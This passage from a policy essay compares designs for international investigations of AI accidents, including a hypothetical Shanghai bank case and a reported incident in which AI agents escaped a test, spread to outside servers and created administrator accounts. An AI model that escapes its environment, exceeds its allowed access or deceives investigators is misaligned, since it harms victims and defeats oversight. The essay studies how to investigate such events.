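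Shany and Schmitt still think such a body would be useful, mainly to states with limited technical skills, to groups of states that want to accuse an attacker together, and to organisations that impose sanctions. Even a capable state may want outside confirmation. After the 2018 nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury, Britain asked the OPCW to check its scientists' identification of the substance. Shany and Schmitt conclude that Britain wanted credibility rather than technical help.

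A powerful state might also use a joint investigation body if it were wrongly accused of an attack after an AI accident. American intelligence agencies may be good at finding out who attacked the United States, but they cannot easily convince Beijing that they did not attack a Chinese bank. Washington would therefore benefit from an investigator Beijing believed. The accused government would have a reason to open its records after an accident, whereas the guilty side in an ordinary cyberattack hides them.

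In July 2026, shortly before its work at OpenAI began, METR called for independent inquiries into serious misbehaviour by AI agents. According to The Decoder, investigators would establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to deceive anyone. They would also trace the behaviour to particular training runs where possible, and judge whether the developer's remedy would work. A full inquiry might take weeks or months, but a narrower one could publish the basic facts sooner. The proposal fits an accident at a company well, but a dispute between governments would require additions, such as a way to decide who appoints the investigators and whether they may question officials.

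### Four designs for an investigation

The table shows plausible versions of four designs. The times are rough estimates, except those for the no-blame inquiry, which follow the timetable for air accident investigations.

| | Joint two-state team | Standing international body | Independent experts | No-blame inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Establish facts that both governments accept | Establish facts and name those responsible | Examine the evidence and publish an opinion | Find the causes and prevent a repeat |
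| Trigger | Either government's request, under an earlier agreement | A victim's request or a vote by member states | An invitation from the developer or victim | Any accident above a set level of severity |
| Access | Each government obtains records from its own companies | Whatever the treaty requires and members actually supply | Whatever the host allows | Legal powers in each country |
| Standard of proof | Both sides agree, or they record where they differ | Reasonable grounds to believe | A stated level of confidence for each finding | The most probable cause |
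| Speed | First findings within days | Months or longer | Days to weeks | First report in 30 days, final report in about a year |
| Publication | An agreed summary | A public report with some names removed | A public report that the host may edit | A public report, with witnesses' statements protected |

A precedent for a **joint team** dates from 1904. In October that year, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. The incident brought Britain and Russia close to war, but they agreed to set up an international commission, which, as Shany and Schmitt note, had authority to establish responsibility and apportion blame. Its five admirals, including one from each side, reported in February 1905 that no torpedo boats had been present, and Russia paid compensation.

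The North Sea commission took about three months from the agreement that created it, but it gave both governments an alternative to fighting. Fyodor Martens, the Russian diplomat who had introduced the rules for such inquiries in 1899, had hoped that they would gain time in a dispute. The commission also included admirals from three other countries who could break a tie, whereas a team from only two states would have nobody to do so.

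A **standing body** could keep trained staff and tested procedures ready, but it would be the hardest design to agree on. The IIT's record also suggests that members may withhold evidence from a body that can name them as responsible. Its main advantage is for countries such as India or Brazil, which might be harmed by an American or Chinese system but lack the influence to demand a joint inquiry.

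**Independent experts** can start quickly because nobody has to negotiate a treaty. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and was on the premises that evening. But experts who depend on invitations have to consider whether companies will keep inviting them. Wijk and colleagues say they worried about discouraging other companies from letting investigators in, and that this affected some of their decisions about the text, though they stand by their conclusions. A law that required companies to admit investigators after serious incidents would remove much of this pressure.

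A **no-blame inquiry** would copy the rules for air accidents that states agreed under the Chicago Convention on civil aviation. The country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated it may send representatives. Pilots and engineers are more willing to admit mistakes because the purpose is to prevent further accidents rather than assign blame.

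The United States and China already use this system. In March 2022 a Boeing 737 belonging to China Eastern Airlines crashed in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. Chinese officials led the inquiry, American experts took part, and a US government laboratory in Washington helped recover the cockpit recording. China published a short preliminary account within a month but had not published a final report three years later. The two countries cooperated on the technical work despite poor political relations, but China, which led the inquiry, kept control of what the public learned.

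### The Shanghai bank under two of these designs

Suppose first that Washington and Beijing had agreed on a joint team before the accident, and each had posted two engineers to its embassy in the other's capital. At hour 14 the US government learns of the escaped agents and tells Beijing. By hour 18 the bank, the hosting firm in Singapore and the American company have copied their records, and the two governments have exchanged hashes of them. The hashes make any later change to the records detectable, and no one has yet had to share a secret.

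Chinese members of the team then choose 50 of the agents' actions at random from the bank's logs, and the company must produce the transcript of the agent responsible for each one. METR's team similarly picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the actions that had produced them. If the company had removed or altered the records behind 10% of the agents' actions, a check of 50 would include at least one of those actions more than 99% of the time. If it had tampered with the records behind only 1%, the check would miss the tampering about 60% of the time, so the team also examines the most damaging actions.

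On the second day, the Chinese engineers visit the company. They read the agents' original instructions and the test plan on a machine with no network connection, and check that the plan matches the hash the company registered beforehand. On the third day, the team reports that the agents came from the company's test and that nothing in their instructions mentioned the bank. It adds that it has not yet examined whether any US agency was involved.

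Trouble would probably start there, because the company might have a classified contract with the Pentagon that the American members would refuse to show Chinese officials. The investigators' report would have to record the refusal. Beijing would still have much better evidence than a denial, and could ask for a narrower assurance, such as sworn statements from the employees who had set up the test.

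Under a no-blame inquiry, China would lead because the damage was in Shanghai. The United States and Singapore would each send a representative and use their own laws to obtain the company's and the hosting firm's records. Employees could speak more freely because no court could use their statements against them. Within 30 days, the inquiry would publish a preliminary account of how the agents left the test and why nobody noticed. The final report might recommend that companies stop letting test agents rent servers.

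This inquiry would be better at preventing another accident, but it would not formally decide whether Washington was responsible. Its account of the agents' instructions might persuade Beijing anyway, although a month is a long time to leave the suspicion unanswered. If investigators found signs of a deliberate attack, they would have to pass the case to someone else. Air accident investigators already must alert the security authorities when they suspect sabotage.

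Governments could use the two designs in sequence. A joint team could spend a few days investigating origin and instructions, then give its preserved records to a slower inquiry into causes. The governments would need to agree in advance that the inquiry could not share employees' statements with the joint team, or employees would have little reason to be frank.

### Secrets, refusals and delay

Both sides would have secrets to protect. OpenAI limited METR's team to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning and removed details of how it had trained and used the main model. It would show a Chinese official less, and the bank would hesitate to let Americans study its defences. But the joint team in the example could establish what the agents had been told to do without seeing model weights or training methods. If even the instructions were too sensitive to share, an expert from a country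 that both governments trusted could read them and answer agreed questions.

In the Salisbury case, the OPCW published a summary and sent the full report confidentially to its members. A joint team could do the same, though each government should assume that the other's intelligence agencies will read anything it hands over. That is a good reason to let visitors inspect records on site without keeping copies.

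India refused Pakistan's request for a joint inquiry into a stray Indian missile, and Washington or Beijing might refuse a similar request. Chinese and American researchers jointly studied public accusations of cyberattacks for a Carnegie Endowment collection and found that the two countries disagree about who is accountable in cyberspace and how to settle disputes. Both governments would be unlikely to accept a treaty that let foreigners investigate any suspected cyberattack, because both spy.

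An agreement limited to accidents at private AI companies would require less of governments. It could exempt intelligence agencies from questioning and let either side end the inquiry. A government with something to hide would use these provisions, and an innocent one might too, to protect an unrelated secret. The agreement would therefore be most useful when the accused government was innocent and the company was willing to open its records, which is also when a mistaken accusation would do the most needless damage.

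The IIT took years to report on attacks in Syria, and METR's report came out six weeks after the agents left Hugging Face, both too late to help leaders in the first days of a crisis. But once OpenAI and Hugging Face compared credentials, they connected their cases in less than a day. An investigation can publish such a match long before it understands why the agents acted as they did. It should send its findings to the two governments separately from the hotline, so that a dispute over blame does not interrupt the engineers.

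Early findings would depend on what people saved in the first hours. When OpenAI's staff responded on 20 July, they shut down software the agents had created, deleted 22 administrator accounts and began rebuilding affected systems. They were right to treat stopping the agents as urgent, and they preserved some of the agents' files, but a suspicious government could still ask what had been on the machines they wiped. Companies should therefore copy an affected machine before wiping it, unless that would let the attack continue, and send a hash of the copy to somebody outside the company.
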